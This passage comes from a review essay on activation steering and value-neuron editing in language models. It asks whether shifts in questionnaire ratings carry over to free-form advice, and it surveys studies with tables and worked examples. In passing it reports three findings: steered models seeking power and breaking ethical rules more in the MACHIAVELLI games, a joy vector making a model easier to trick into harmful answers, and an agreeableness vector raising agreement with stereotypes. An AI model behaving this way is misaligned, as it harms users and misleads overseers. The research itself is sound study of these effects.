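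These results required editing the 30% most selective neurons in the whole model, about 138,000 in Llama-3-8B. When Harada and Hamada altered neurons in layer 16 alone, targeted success was close to zero. Edits in that layer had changed the probe's output most of the time for some traits, but they hardly changed the model's answer. Harada and Hamada suggest that other parts of the network counteract or dilute the change.

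Editing 30% of a model's neurons is also a large disturbance, and they report no comparison with editing an equal number of random neurons. Extraversion was the label they could produce most reliably, but the model also often gave it when they aimed for a different one. Part of their success with extraversion could therefore reflect a tendency to answer "Extraversion" whenever the model is heavily disturbed. They suggest another explanation, that the extraversion neurons overlap more with those of other traits. A control with random neurons would help decide between the two.

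The model's output was a single word naming a trait, so the study tests whether the model recognises which trait a statement describes, not whether it endorses the statement or how it behaves. A person who hates parties can still correctly say that "Is talkative" is a statement about extraversion. If an edited model answers "Agreeableness" instead, it has misclassified the statement, and there is no reason to think it has become kinder.

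Harada and Hamada's probes could identify traits early in the network, whereas studies of how models express a personality in their replies had found the clearest differences in later layers. They attribute this to the task, since sorting statements by trait may need only early processing, while replying in character may depend more on later layers. Researchers could test the same neurons further without a new search by asking the edited model to rate the 60 statements, scoring the ratings with the reversed items, and then asking it for advice.

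### Detection without control

The gap between the probe and the label fits a wider pattern. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into many components, few of them active at once. In two Gemma-2 models, they measured what each feature responds to separately from how it affects the output. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it moderately did not steer the text, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". Another had no words for hair among the tokens that activated it most, yet amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair.

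Few features scored highly on both measures. Features that detected words were mostly in the first half of the network, while those that promoted words were mostly in the last third. Harada and Hamada's neurons were concentrated in two bands, both before the last third. These neurons could still affect behaviour, because Arad and colleagues measured whether a feature promoted particular words, and a neuron in the middle of the network could influence a decision less directly.

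*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap for individual neurons. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B about real entities and invented ones, such as the capital of a country that doesn't exist. Probes on the model's activations told the two apart perfectly, and a single neuron separated them with 88% accuracy. But when the researchers disabled the 500 neurons in one layer that best separated the two, the model's behaviour did not change. Other neurons may have carried the same information, so this does not prove that the 500 were irrelevant. Adding a direction that separated the two groups perfectly even made the model fabricate more answers.

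Sometimes a single direction can be used both to detect a behaviour and to control it. In the same model, Galeone and colleagues found a direction that distinguished plain JSON, a common data format, from JSON wrapped in formatting marks. Adding that direction removed the marks every time. Researchers therefore have to test, for each behaviour, whether a given set of neurons both detects and controls it.

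Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared many directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models while keeping the side effects on unrelated text equal. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best directions for steering differed from the best ones for detection. In a case closer to giving advice, *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could read the expertise of a model's audience from its activations, but steering along that direction did not change the model's behaviour as expected. A model's activations could similarly encode that a user cares about security without this affecting its advice.

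### Interventions that change ratings

Several studies also change models' ratings or stated opinions. The broadest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who steered 14 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters along their directions for the moral foundations, each built from about 200 scenarios. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, ratings on the second edition of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) rose and fell steadily with steering strength.

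The steering also shifted PVQ ratings and answers to a question about political ideology, broadly in line with links that psychologists have found in people. These directions evidently affect more than one questionnaire. But Yu and colleagues calculated all the scores from the probabilities the model gave to points on a rating scale, so the results only show consistency between ratings.

A smaller study had much less success. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, tested six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and compared them with 1,282 Norwegian respondents. The questionnaire has six items for each foundation, each rated from 1 to 6, so scores run from 6 to 36. The researchers calculated the model's average rating from the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6 as its next token.

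The researchers also used two control items that an attentive respondent should answer in a predictable way. Three models failed because they gave similar ratings to every item, even though their average scores looked close to human. A fourth, Qwen3-8B, had a 99% chance of passing with the usual scale but only about 30% when the researchers reversed the meaning of the numbers. It seems to have relied on the position of the digits instead of their labels. Telling it to answer as an ordinary Norwegian respondent raised its chance of passing on the reversed scale to about 98%. A rating thus depends partly on how a model uses the scale, which an intervention could change without changing any value.

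Andersen and Dichas then built a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting sentences and added it at layer 15 with a strength of 5. These are the results for Gemma 4 E4B with a pair about loyalty and betrayal:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
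| Towards betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 |

Loyalty rose by 5.7 points, but the effect was not specific to loyalty. Purity rose by 5.9 points and authority by 8.4, while care and fairness fell by almost eight. Steering towards betrayal, which should have lowered loyalty, raised it by 1.0. It also brought the model's overall profile closer to the Norwegian average, cutting the squared distance from 5.42 to 1.87, apparently because it evened out the scores.

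The two larger Qwen models lost nearly all distinction between the foundations. With the loyalty vector, their five scores were within 0.13 points of one another. Prompts worked far better. In the three models that passed the basic check, personas that stressed either care and fairness or the other three foundations moved the scores in the expected directions, with a combined contrast of 20 to 33 points.

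The failure is weak evidence about steering in general. Andersen and Dichas used a single pair of sentences, which can differ in tone and wording as well as in the value, whereas Yu and colleagues averaged over hundreds of scenarios. Andersen and Dichas also tried only one layer and chose the steering strength on a model that had failed the attention check. The study does show that a higher score on one scale can come from a general disturbance. Andersen and Dichas did not have the steered models write advice or respond to a dilemma, so the study would not have tested conduct even if the steering had been selective.

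Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, trained a probe on each attention head in Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish liberal from conservative texts. The best probe was 90% accurate. They then selected the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, a quarter of the total, and shifted each head's output along the difference between its average outputs for the two groups of texts, with a strength of 25.

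The test was the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions on subjects such as the economy, religion and sex. The model had to choose one of four answers, from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". In English, the intervention moved the model's position in the intended direction across all eleven wordings of the prompt, and the same vectors shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. Because the effect held across wordings and languages, it is unlikely to depend on a few English keywords.

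However, the intervention made the model give many more useless answers in some languages. In Turkish, steering the model in the liberal direction raised the number of useless answers from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62, so fewer than half of the propositions received a usable answer. In Romanian, steering it in the conservative direction raised the number from 2.9 to 25.6. In English, the number never exceeded 1.4 on average at this strength.

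Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that forced choices may not capture a model's natural behaviour. They cite earlier research that found different political leanings in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones. They did not test whether the steered model would summarise a tax proposal differently or give a voter different advice. Steering effects can fade in free-form text, so the shift on the compass does not establish either change.

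## An answering style or a disposition

Suppose that amplifying a set of neurons raises a model's security ratings without changing its other ratings or damaging its text. The neurons then clearly affect how the model fills in a questionnaire. They might help make the model favour safe options in general, or they might affect only how it responds to survey statements.

### The two hypotheses

In any situation s where a model can favour security or not, let P(s) be the probability that it does. On a questionnaire, favouring security means agreeing with the portrait. In advice, it means recommending the safer option. The effect of an edit in that situation is

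Δ(s) = P(s) after the edit − P(s) before the edit

Under the disposition hypothesis, Δ is positive on average across many different situations where security is at stake, including those that involve no rating and never mention security. It should be close to zero where security is not at stake. Under the answering-style hypothesis, Δ is positive for questionnaire items and close to zero everywhere else.

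For example, a researcher could write 100 messages like the one from the woman at the insurance company, each with a safe option and a risky one. If the original model recommends the safe option in 40 of them and the edited model in 58, the average Δ is 0.18, which is evidence that the edit changed a disposition. If the edited model still recommends it in about 40, even though its security rating has risen from 3 to 5, the edit has probably changed an answering style.

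The questionnaire itself can also help distinguish the hypotheses. An answering style may depend on the format, so its effect could shrink or vanish when a researcher reverses the scale or asks the model to answer in its own words, whereas the effect of a disposition should survive both changes. A set of several thousand neurons may well include some that affect answering style and some that affect disposition, in which case the edit would change the advice, but by much less than one would expect from the ratings.

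Survey scores can change for reasons that have little to do with values. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on eight datasets, half of them political and half neutral. They ran the test almost 2,700 times, using ten wordings of the prompt. Neutral text changed the scores about as often as political text did. In the Mistral model, all eight datasets significantly changed both the social and the economic score. There is no obvious reason for neutral text to change a model's politics, so the shifts probably reflect a change in how the models answer such tests. But the study measured only test scores, so a broader change remains possible.

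### Three other explanations

The neurons might simply make value-related words, such as "safety" and "stable", more likely, without encoding an answering style or a disposition. Editing them would then fill the advice with warnings about risk, and an LLM judge might score it as more security-minded even if the model still recommended the start-up.

The neurons could also help the model play an assigned role more fully, since Su and colleagues located them while the model was playing a person with a given value. If so, amplifying them would change the model's answers in character but not its advice to an ordinary user.

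Finally, the neurons might make the model follow instructions more closely. Amplifying them would then raise the security score when a prompt asks for an answer that puts security first. If the prompt instead told the model to ignore security, amplifying them would lower the score if they control compliance, but raise it if they control a disposition towards security.

| What the neurons affect | Effect on the recommended option | Revealing test |
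|---|---|---|
| Answering style | None | Ask for the same judgement without a scale |
| Disposition | Changes it in many situations | Vary the situation and never name the value |
| Value vocabulary | None, though the reply mentions the value more | Score the recommendation separately from the wording |
| Playing a role | Changes it only when the model has a role | Remove the role |
| Compliance | Changes it towards whatever the prompt asks for | Ask for the opposite value |

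### When a disposition does not show

The edited model might have a stronger disposition towards security even if it recommended the safe option no more often than before. Similarly, a fragile glass wrapped in packing material would survive being struck, but most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition. The example is a counterexample to the simple analysis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Dispositions* (2006) starts from, on which a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it.

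A system prompt could hide a model's disposition in the same way. Suppose the edit has made the model lean towards secure jobs, but a careers service instructs it to give both options equal weight. The instruction could keep this leaning out of the model's replies, since prompts can override steering.

Something can also mimic a disposition it lacks. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but striking it makes a sound that a nearby person hates so much that he tears the dish apart. Similarly, an edit that damages a model could make it fall back on stock phrases about being careful and consulting an expert, which a judge might mistake for a concern with security.

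A third complication is that a test can create the disposition it is meant to detect. The encyclopedia describes a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Questionnaires might do the same. A portrait of a man who avoids danger introduces security into the model's context, which may produce a leaning that the model lacks when it reads about a start-up.

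Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen argue that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. Whether or not they are right about glasses, their reply suggests that experimenters should state the conditions under which they expect a behaviour. For example, "The model values security" is too vague to test, but an experiment could refute "The model recommends the safer job more often when a user asks for advice and there is no system prompt."

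A defender of the disposition hypothesis who says that something masked the disposition should identify the mask and show that the effect appears without it. Otherwise, masking could be used to explain away every negative result. In the example, the test would be to run the same messages again without the careers service's instruction.

Whether a masked disposition matters depends on the purpose. *On Dispositional Masks* distinguishes ascribing a disposition in order to explain an event from ascribing one in order to predict what will happen. A careers service that always uses the same system prompt mainly needs to predict what the model will do under that prompt. A developer who releases the model's weights also needs to know about masked leanings, because other people will run the model with different prompts.

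Dispositions also come in degrees. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman object to the simple analysis partly because one glass can be more disposed to break than another, whereas a single conditional is either true or false. This is another reason to average Δ over many situations.

### Two hard cases

The first hard case is a model that writes about tradition more often after an edit but makes the same recommendations. Suppose 100 users ask whether to marry in a registry office or, as their parents wish, in church. Before the edit, the model mentions family customs in 30 replies and recommends the church in 45. Afterwards, it mentions customs in 80 replies but still recommends the church in 45.

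The result best fits neurons for value vocabulary. The change appears in free text, so it isn't an answering style, but it isn't a disposition to choose in line with tradition either. A comparison that asks a judge only which reply expresses tradition more strongly would mistakenly count the edit as a success.

The edit could still affect the user's decision, since she may give her grandparents' customs more weight after reading more about them. The researcher should also check how often the unedited model chose each option. If it recommended the registry office in 99 of the 100 cases, a moderate shift towards tradition might never have changed the recommendation. The most informative dilemmas are therefore those where the unedited model's choices are fairly evenly split.

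Another model changes its choices, but only when the scenario names the value. The edit makes it advise the woman to keep her job if she writes that security matters in her family, but has no effect if she mentions only that her contract is permanent and that the start-up has enough money for eight months. Her security is at stake in both messages, so the edit has not produced a general disposition. But it has changed more than an answering style, because the model gives different advice when she names the value.

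The disposition hypothesis is hard to defend here by appealing to masking. Packing can keep a fragile glass from breaking, but nothing in the message without the word "security" works against a leaning towards security. The neurons have a narrower effect, which depends on the word itself or on the request the model infers from it.

Two further messages would help to tell these apart. In the first, the woman writes that she does not care about security. If the edit still makes the model recommend her present job, the word "security" is probably the trigger, whereas a shift towards the start-up would suggest that the model is following her wishes. In the second, she mentions security only to say that the start-up's office has a security desk. A shift towards her present job would then be strong evidence for a keyword effect, since the word has nothing to do with her choice.

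### The gap in unedited models

In unedited models, chosen actions often don't match stated values. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found substantial gaps in six models, and the gaps varied by value, culture and topic. For free-form advice, the best evidence comes from *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, which used 4,941 requests for guidance without any mention of a value. GPT-4o answered all of them, and three other models answered a sample of 500.

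The study scored how closely the values a model said its advice should encourage matched those its advice expressed, with 1 as a perfect match. The four models scored between 0.44 and 0.48, while random labels scored about 0.30. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering lowered the score for three of them and raised it slightly for Gemini-3-Flash. GPT-4o often endorsed benevolence and self-direction, but its advice matched its statements on these values hardly better than chance.

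These scores probably overstate the conflict, because the study treats a value that the advice never mentions as neutral. If a model endorses seven values and its short reply expresses three, the other four count as mismatches. For GPT-4o without reasoning, the study's distance measure works out to about 3.4 steps per reply across all ten values, counting a change from "encourage" to "neutral" as one step and from "encourage" to "discourage" as two. Leaving out three or four endorsed values would be enough to produce that distance.

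In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Exploring the value-action gap*, Lakerveld (2026) found a gap between stated values and chosen actions in newer open models from the Gemma 4, GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.6 families. Asked whether they agreed with a value, the models most often chose "strongly agree" (35.8% of responses). Given six possible actions in the same dilemma, they most often chose one that supported the value only mildly (32.1%). This is largely a difference in strength. A person can care a great deal about security and still think that a small precaution is enough, but Lakerveld's distance measure rests on the assumption that strong agreement should go with strong action.

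Lakerveld also gave the models cultural and political personas, which usually narrowed the gap. With moderate personas, the average distance in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.642 to 0.379, on a scale that runs up to 2. Tests that assign the model a role may therefore show a closer link between ratings and choices than ordinary conversations would.

Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking each question ten times. Mistral-7B gave the same rating every time on all 40 PVQ items. When it responded to the same items in its own words, it took a consistent stance on only 10% of them, partly because it sometimes repeated the question without giving an opinion. Stable ratings therefore need not reflect a stable opinion.

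Du and colleagues also found that most models chose actions that fitted the value they had just picked. But the prompt asked for both answers at once and told the model to base its action on the value. The result therefore shows that the models can act on a stated value when told to, but not that they do so unprompted.

None of these studies is enough to decide between the hypotheses about neurons, because testing transfer requires comparing how an edit changes a model's ratings with how it changes the model's advice. A model might rate security highly and still recommend the start-up, and an edit could lower both its rating of security and its chance of recommending the safer job. The edit would then transfer, even though the ratings and the advice disagreed before and after it.

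### Separating prompted and intrinsic values

Han and colleagues made such a comparison in their study distinguishing intrinsic from prompted values. They collected 26,334 opening messages related to Schwartz's values from two large collections of real chatbot conversations. Their main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered these messages both without a system prompt and with one instructing it to prioritise a particular value. They used 500 variants of this prompt so that the results would not depend too heavily on any single wording.

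GPT-4o-mini then sorted the responses into those that expressed the value and those that did not. The researchers used the difference between these groups to calculate two vectors for each value. They calculated the intrinsic vector from responses without a system prompt and the prompted vector from those with one.

A weakness is that the two groups of responses answer different questions. In a published example for achievement, the response that expresses the value answers a user who asks how to increase a salary, while the response that doesn't express it answers a user who wants to stop measuring self-worth by productivity. Averaging over thousands of messages removes accidental differences, but answers to questions about salaries will still tend to be about success. The vector may therefore partly encode a topic.

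To find value neurons, Han and colleagues compared each neuron's column, the direction in which it writes, with the intrinsic and prompted vectors. Suppose the intrinsic vector for security were (3, 1) and the prompted vector (3, −1). Both point mainly along (1, 0), the shared axis. They differ in the second dimension, so (0, 1) is the intrinsic-unique axis and (0, −1) the prompted-unique axis. The model's real vectors have 3,584 numbers each, but the two still span a plane, and singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds the same kind of axes in it.

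The researchers kept the 15% of neurons whose columns had the largest component in this plane. They then assigned a neuron to an axis if its direction in the plane was within 30 degrees of it:

| Column within the plane | Nearest axis | Angle | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | Shared | 14° | Shared |
| (0.2, 1) | Intrinsic-unique | 11° | Intrinsic-unique |
| (0.2, −1) | Prompted-unique | 11° | Prompted-unique |
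| (1, 1) | Shared and intrinsic-unique, equally near | 45° | None |

They also removed from each vector the part that lies along the other one. For the intrinsic vector v and the prompted vector p, the remainder is

r = v − ((v · p) / (p · p)) · p

In the example, v · p = 8 and p · p = 10, so r = (3, 1) − 0.8 · (3, −1) = (0.6, 1.8). Steering with this remainder shows the effect of the intrinsic vector without its overlap with the prompted one. The remainder is about 60% as long as the original vector, so it shifts the model's activations less at the same steering strength.

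### Ratings compared with free answers

Han and colleagues tested the vectors on the PVQ in two formats. In the questionnaire format, the model chose one of the six usual answers. In the free-form format, it responded to the 40 items in its own words, and GPT-4o scored the responses from 0 to 10. The paper reports the changes only in points. The table here converts them to percentages by dividing each change by the range of its scale, which is 5 points for the questionnaire and 10 for the free-form responses. The figures are for English and are averaged over the ten values.

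| Steering vector | Change in ratings | Share of range | Change in free answers | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | 37% | +1.03 | 10% |
| Prompted | +2.44 | 49% | +1.12 | 11% |
| Intrinsic without the overlap | +0.23 | 5% | +0.57 | 6% |
| Prompted without the overlap | +1.31 | 26% | +0.52 | 5% |

By this measure, the full vectors moved the ratings about four times as far as they moved the free answers. The gap was wider in Llama-3.1-8B at a steering strength of 2, where the intrinsic vector moved the ratings by 24% of the range and the free answers by 3%.

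However, the two scales are not strictly comparable. The model produces the ratings itself, while GPT-4o scores the free answers and may rarely use the ends of its scale. The starting points may also differ. If the free answers already scored 8 before steering, a rise of 1.03 would be about half of the increase still possible. Han and colleagues found that steering had less effect on questionnaire scores that were already high, with correlations of −0.66 for the intrinsic vectors and −0.74 for the prompted ones.

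The tuning also favours the ratings, because the researchers chose the layer and steering strength that worked best on the PVQ while keeping the loss of general knowledge within a set limit. A different layer might have worked better for free answers. The free-form test is also close to the questionnaire, because the model still responds to the portraits.

Comparing each vector with what remains of it after the overlap is removed avoids the difference in scales. In English, the intrinsic vector kept 12% of its effect on ratings and 55% of its effect on free answers, while the prompted vector kept 54% of its effect on ratings and 46% of its effect on free answers. The contrast was similar across all five languages tested, where the intrinsic vector kept 27% for ratings and 49% for free answers, and the prompted vector kept 73% and 50%. In this model, the part specific to unprompted behaviour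 therefore matters relatively more for free answers, and the part specific to prompting matters relatively more for ratings.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the intrinsic remainder had almost no effect on free answers in English. This would be a reason to expect imperfect transfer from ratings to free text, but the result may not hold for other models.

### Neurons, wording and actions

The neuron experiments used the same questionnaire. Han and colleagues multiplied the activations of each group by 7 in the larger Qwen model and by 2 in the other two models. These are the changes in English PVQ ratings:

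| Neurons amplified | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | +1.28 | +1.07 | +0.34 |
| Intrinsic-unique | +0.03 | +0.43 | +0.35 |
| Prompted-unique | +0.66 | +0.59 | +0.39 |

The shared neurons had the largest effect in both larger models. They are also the most numerous group in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so a fair comparison would need equal numbers of neurons from each group. The smallest model's gains didn't carry over to other languages, and its average across all five languages fell by about 0.4 points for every group.

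Multiplying the activations of the intrinsic-unique neurons hardly changed the larger Qwen model's English ratings, possibly because a one-line portrait contains few of the circumstances these neurons respond to, so there was little activation to multiply. If so, a search based on survey items would miss some of the neurons most relevant to ordinary advice.

Han and colleagues chart the neuron results for the situational dilemmas as wins, ties and losses against the unedited model. They conclude that both shared and unique neurons can make a model express a value, and that the shared ones often do so more strongly. This is direct evidence that value neurons affect free text, although Han and colleagues found these neurons using free responses, not a questionnaire. But a win doesn't necessarily mean that the edited model recommended something different from the unedited one.

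In one example from the steering experiments, a team leader asks whether a colleague with problems at home should work extra hours to meet a deadline. The unsteered model suggested a private talk, flexible hours, sharing out the work and perhaps a later deadline. With the intrinsic benevolence vector, the model was firmer, first advising the leader not to ask for extra hours, but it then suggested much the same measures.

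The judge, GPT-4o-mini, seems fairly reliable. It agreed with human annotators 91.5% of the time on 300 items. Three other models used as judges for the dilemmas agreed with it only moderately, but the overall trends were the same.

The third test, Value Portrait, has 284 items made from real user queries and model responses. The model rates on a six-point scale how close each response is to its own thinking. Steering raised these scores too. The items resemble ordinary conversations more than PVQ portraits do, but the model still answers with a rating, so an answering style could explain the result.

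Some findings fit the rival explanations. When the model was steered towards achievement with the prompted remainder, the part specific to prompting, frequent words in its replies to dilemmas included "achieve", "excellence" and "goal". With the ordinary intrinsic vector, they included "work", "project" and "high". Across all values, the share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.20 with the prompted remainder and 0.36 with the intrinsic vector. The remainder thus seems to promote a narrow value vocabulary. It also makes the model follow instructions more closely in unrelated tasks, such as using the requested grammatical gender in a translation.

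When Han and colleagues plotted the axes shared by intrinsic and prompted values, related values lay close together, in a pattern resembling Schwartz's circle of ten values. The axes for the differences between intrinsic and prompted values showed no such pattern. This is evidence that the shared axes encode what the values mean, but it doesn't show whether they reflect a disposition or a vocabulary effect, because words for related values also tend to occur in similar texts.

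The best evidence for a disposition comes from the MACHIAVELLI text adventures, where the score depends on what the model does. Han and colleagues steered the larger Qwen model and measured the change relative to its normal play:

| Behaviour in the games | Power vector (intrinsic) | Power vector (prompted) | Benevolence vector (intrinsic) | Benevolence vector (prompted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | +6.6% | +11.3% | −3.2% | −3.1% |
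| Violating ethical rules | +9.0% | +12.3% | −9.8% | −7.5% |

All eight changes are in the expected direction. General damage to the model would not easily explain why power and benevolence had opposite effects, and an answering style cannot explain the changes, since the games involve no ratings. But the test covered only two of the ten values in one model, and it used steering vectors, which may affect behaviour in ways that amplifying the value neurons would not.

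## Transfer to free-form writing and advice

Han and colleagues built their vectors from ordinary chatbot replies. Fewer researchers have derived an intervention from questionnaire scores and then tried it on free text. Frising and Balcells (2025) come closest in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, although they studied personality and used steering vectors instead of neurons.

### Directions fitted to inventory scores

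To get many personalities with known scores, Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five inventory as each of 406 fictional characters. The model gave a rating and a short explanation for every item. For example, it disagreed with "I feel little concern for others" as Tony Soprano and strongly agreed as Logan Roy, the media tycoon in *Succession*. The ratings gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations became a description of the character.

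They then put each description in the system prompt, asked the model ten ordinary questions and recorded its activations. For each trait and layer, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score s. Calling this average a, they fitted

s = w · a + b

where w is a list of weights and b a constant. The direction w can serve as a probe, because w · a predicts the score, and also as a steering vector.

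A good fit proves little here because w has thousands of weights and at most 41 averages to fit. Each trait has ten items rated from 1 to 5, so only 41 totals are possible. A better test used adjectives associated with high or low levels of each trait. The directions cleanly separated the high-trait adjectives from the low-trait ones, so they carry information about the traits.

The main steering test covered only extraversion. The model had to choose the five statements that suited it best from five extraverted and five introverted ones. As Frising and Balcells increased the steering strength, its choices moved in steps from introverted to extraverted statements. This worked reliably only with directions fitted to activations averaged over the whole input. Directions fitted to the last input token failed. The test also closely resembled the original inventory. Frising and Balcells count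 five of the ten statements as already used, but six appear in their printed list of inventory items.

Steering stopped working when the prompt included a description of an extraverted person. The model chose statements that fitted the description at every steering strength, including strengths that had previously made it choose introverted ones.

In the open-ended test, they applied the same vectors while the model answered requests such as "Describe a time when you had to make a difficult decision" or handled a dissatisfied customer. They read the answers and saw minimal change.

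This is weak evidence against transfer. Frising and Balcells didn't score the answers, so they could have missed a moderate shift. Some of the questions, such as one about the primary colours, leave almost no room for personality. They also added the vector only at the final token of the input. A forced choice comes directly after that token, but a long answer continues for hundreds of tokens without the vector being added again. They suggest that the effect may be subtle or that the customer-service setting may have overridden it.

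### One intervention, two formats

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, did score free text. They steered four models of 4 to 70 billion parameters towards emotions and personality traits, using prompts, vectors and fine-tuning. For emotions, they report results in both formats for the same intervention. In one test, the model picked its current emotion from a list. In the others, it described its feelings, recalled an invented memory or continued an ambiguous story, and a GPT-4o model labelled the emotion in the text. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the share of answers that matched the intended emotion:

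| Intervention | Choice from a list | Free text | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 100% | 87.3% | 4.6 |
| Vector in layers 16 and 17, strength 3 | 85.7% | 50.3% | 4.8 |
| Same vector, strength 5 | 98.6% | 74.5% | 4.3 |
| Another vector, in all layers | 1.7% | 72.7% | 4.5 |
| Fine-tuning on emotional text | 46.7% | 73.5% | 4.8 |

The vector in the second row changed the choice much more often than the text, as one would expect if it acted mainly on answering style. But the vector in all layers changed the text and hardly ever the choice. In one published reply, a model steered towards anger in all layers first said that it was a language model without feelings, then described itself as furious at being stuck in a "prison of code". The same disclaimer could easily have kept it from choosing anger on a list, even though its free text was angry.

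The two vectors came from different datasets, so the number of layers may not be the only reason for the contrast. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues injected a vector at different layers, many layers between 8 and 17 gave good results in free text, but only layers 16 and 17 also worked for the list. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a vector of moderate strength also produced the intended emotion more often in free texts (74.6%) than in choices (14.3%). A questionnaire can therefore miss an edit that changes what a model writes, so an auditor who sees no change in the ratings cannot assume that the advice is unchanged.

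An emotion is easier to express in free text than a value, because tone alone can convey it. The angry model fumed about a late-night text message, but that is little evidence of whether it would have given different advice on a job offer.

The personality tests come closer to measuring choices. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured personality with a multiple-choice inventory, open-ended answers to everyday situations, and a classifier that inferred it from writing style. For extraversion, fine-tuning did well on the inventory but poorly on the other two measures. They conclude that success on multiple-choice tests can overstate the effect on behaviour and style. A vector confined to a few middle layers did at least as well as the best prompt on both open-ended measures.

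The conclusion about fine-tuning is shaky because the paper's appendix is inconsistent. The appendix describes fine-tuning as notably weak on the extraversion inventory in one passage and as having the strongest effect there in another. The personality results appear mainly as charts, so it is hard to tell how large the gap is.

Some effects went well beyond self-description. Steering towards joy made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct easier to trick into answering harmful requests, and an agreeableness vector made it agree with stereotypes more often. A developer would want neither change from a more joyful or agreeable model. Broad effects on behaviour are therefore not enough for transfer, because the behaviour must also change in the direction of the value.

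### Survey-style activations and written statements

Leonardo Blas, one of the same researchers, also co-wrote *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026), a larger comparison that includes something close to a direct test of survey-based localisation. The study used 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each Big Five trait, the researchers generated 500 short statements that someone with the trait might make and 500 that someone without it might make. An example for agreeableness is "I like to see the best in others."

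They recorded activations for each statement in two ways. In the survey format, they asked the model whether the statement described it and filled in the answer "Yes" or "No". In the self-description format, they asked the model to talk about itself and filled in the statement as its reply. From both sets they calculated a steering vector in the same way:

v = (average with the trait − average without it) / 2

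Adding v once moves an activation from the midpoint between the two averages to the average for the trait, which makes v a natural unit of strength for each layer. The researchers increased the strength in steps until the text was no longer fluent.

Each vector then faced a 120-item inventory and a set of open-ended situations that GPT-5.1 had written from the inventory's items. In the situations, the model had to continue from "I would" in at most 64 tokens. Blas and colleagues counted how often each type of vector had the strongest effect, with ties counting as wins for both:

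| Source of the vector | Wins on the inventory | Wins on open-ended situations |
|---|---|---|
| Averages, self-description format | 47.3% | 89.5% |
| Averages, survey format | 28.6% | 1.2% |
| Best of four probe-based types, survey format | 27.7% | 2.1% |

The survey-format vectors were fairly competitive on the inventory but almost never the strongest in free text. The first two rows used the same statements and averaging, so the format must account for the difference. Blas and colleagues also trained probes on both sets. The survey-format probes always reached perfect accuracy on held-out statements, while the self-description probes did so in 0.6% of cases. Blas and colleagues attribute this to the "Yes" and "No" in the survey-format activations. If so, the survey-format vectors may largely encode an answering style, agreeing or disagreeing.

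The scoring, however, favoured the winning self-description format. To save money during the search, Blas and colleagues scored the open-ended answers with a classifier trained on the same statements they had used to build the vectors. A vector from the self-description format pushes the model towards writing such statements, and the classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles them. The win rates also don't show whether the survey-format vectors lost narrowly or had no effect. Having GPT-5.1 score the best answers from both formats would help to settle this.

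A comparison using GPT-5.1 gave the self-description vectors an average score of about 8.6 across 13 models, and a detailed personality prompt about 8.3. The maximum score is 10, and a method with no effect scores 6. The vectors scored higher than the prompt in 11 of the 13 models. The averages leave out one other model because almost none of its steering runs gave valid results. Activation steering can therefore have a large effect on what a model says it would do, at least in a short answer to a question written to bring out the trait.

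Blas and colleagues found the strongest effects in free text when they added the vector at every token the model generated, and weaker ones when they added it only at every second, third or fourth token. They found no such difference on the inventory, where each answer was a single letter. This bears on Frising and Balcells's negative finding, because adding a vector only once, before the answer begins, might be too little to shape the whole answer.

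### Transfer between writing tasks

An effect can shrink when the task changes even if it wasn't found through a questionnaire. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built steering vectors for 36 features of writing style, such as a formal tone or rhetorical questions. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer simple questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, with and without each feature. Each vector was the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers. They used the same kind of question to choose the best layer and strength.

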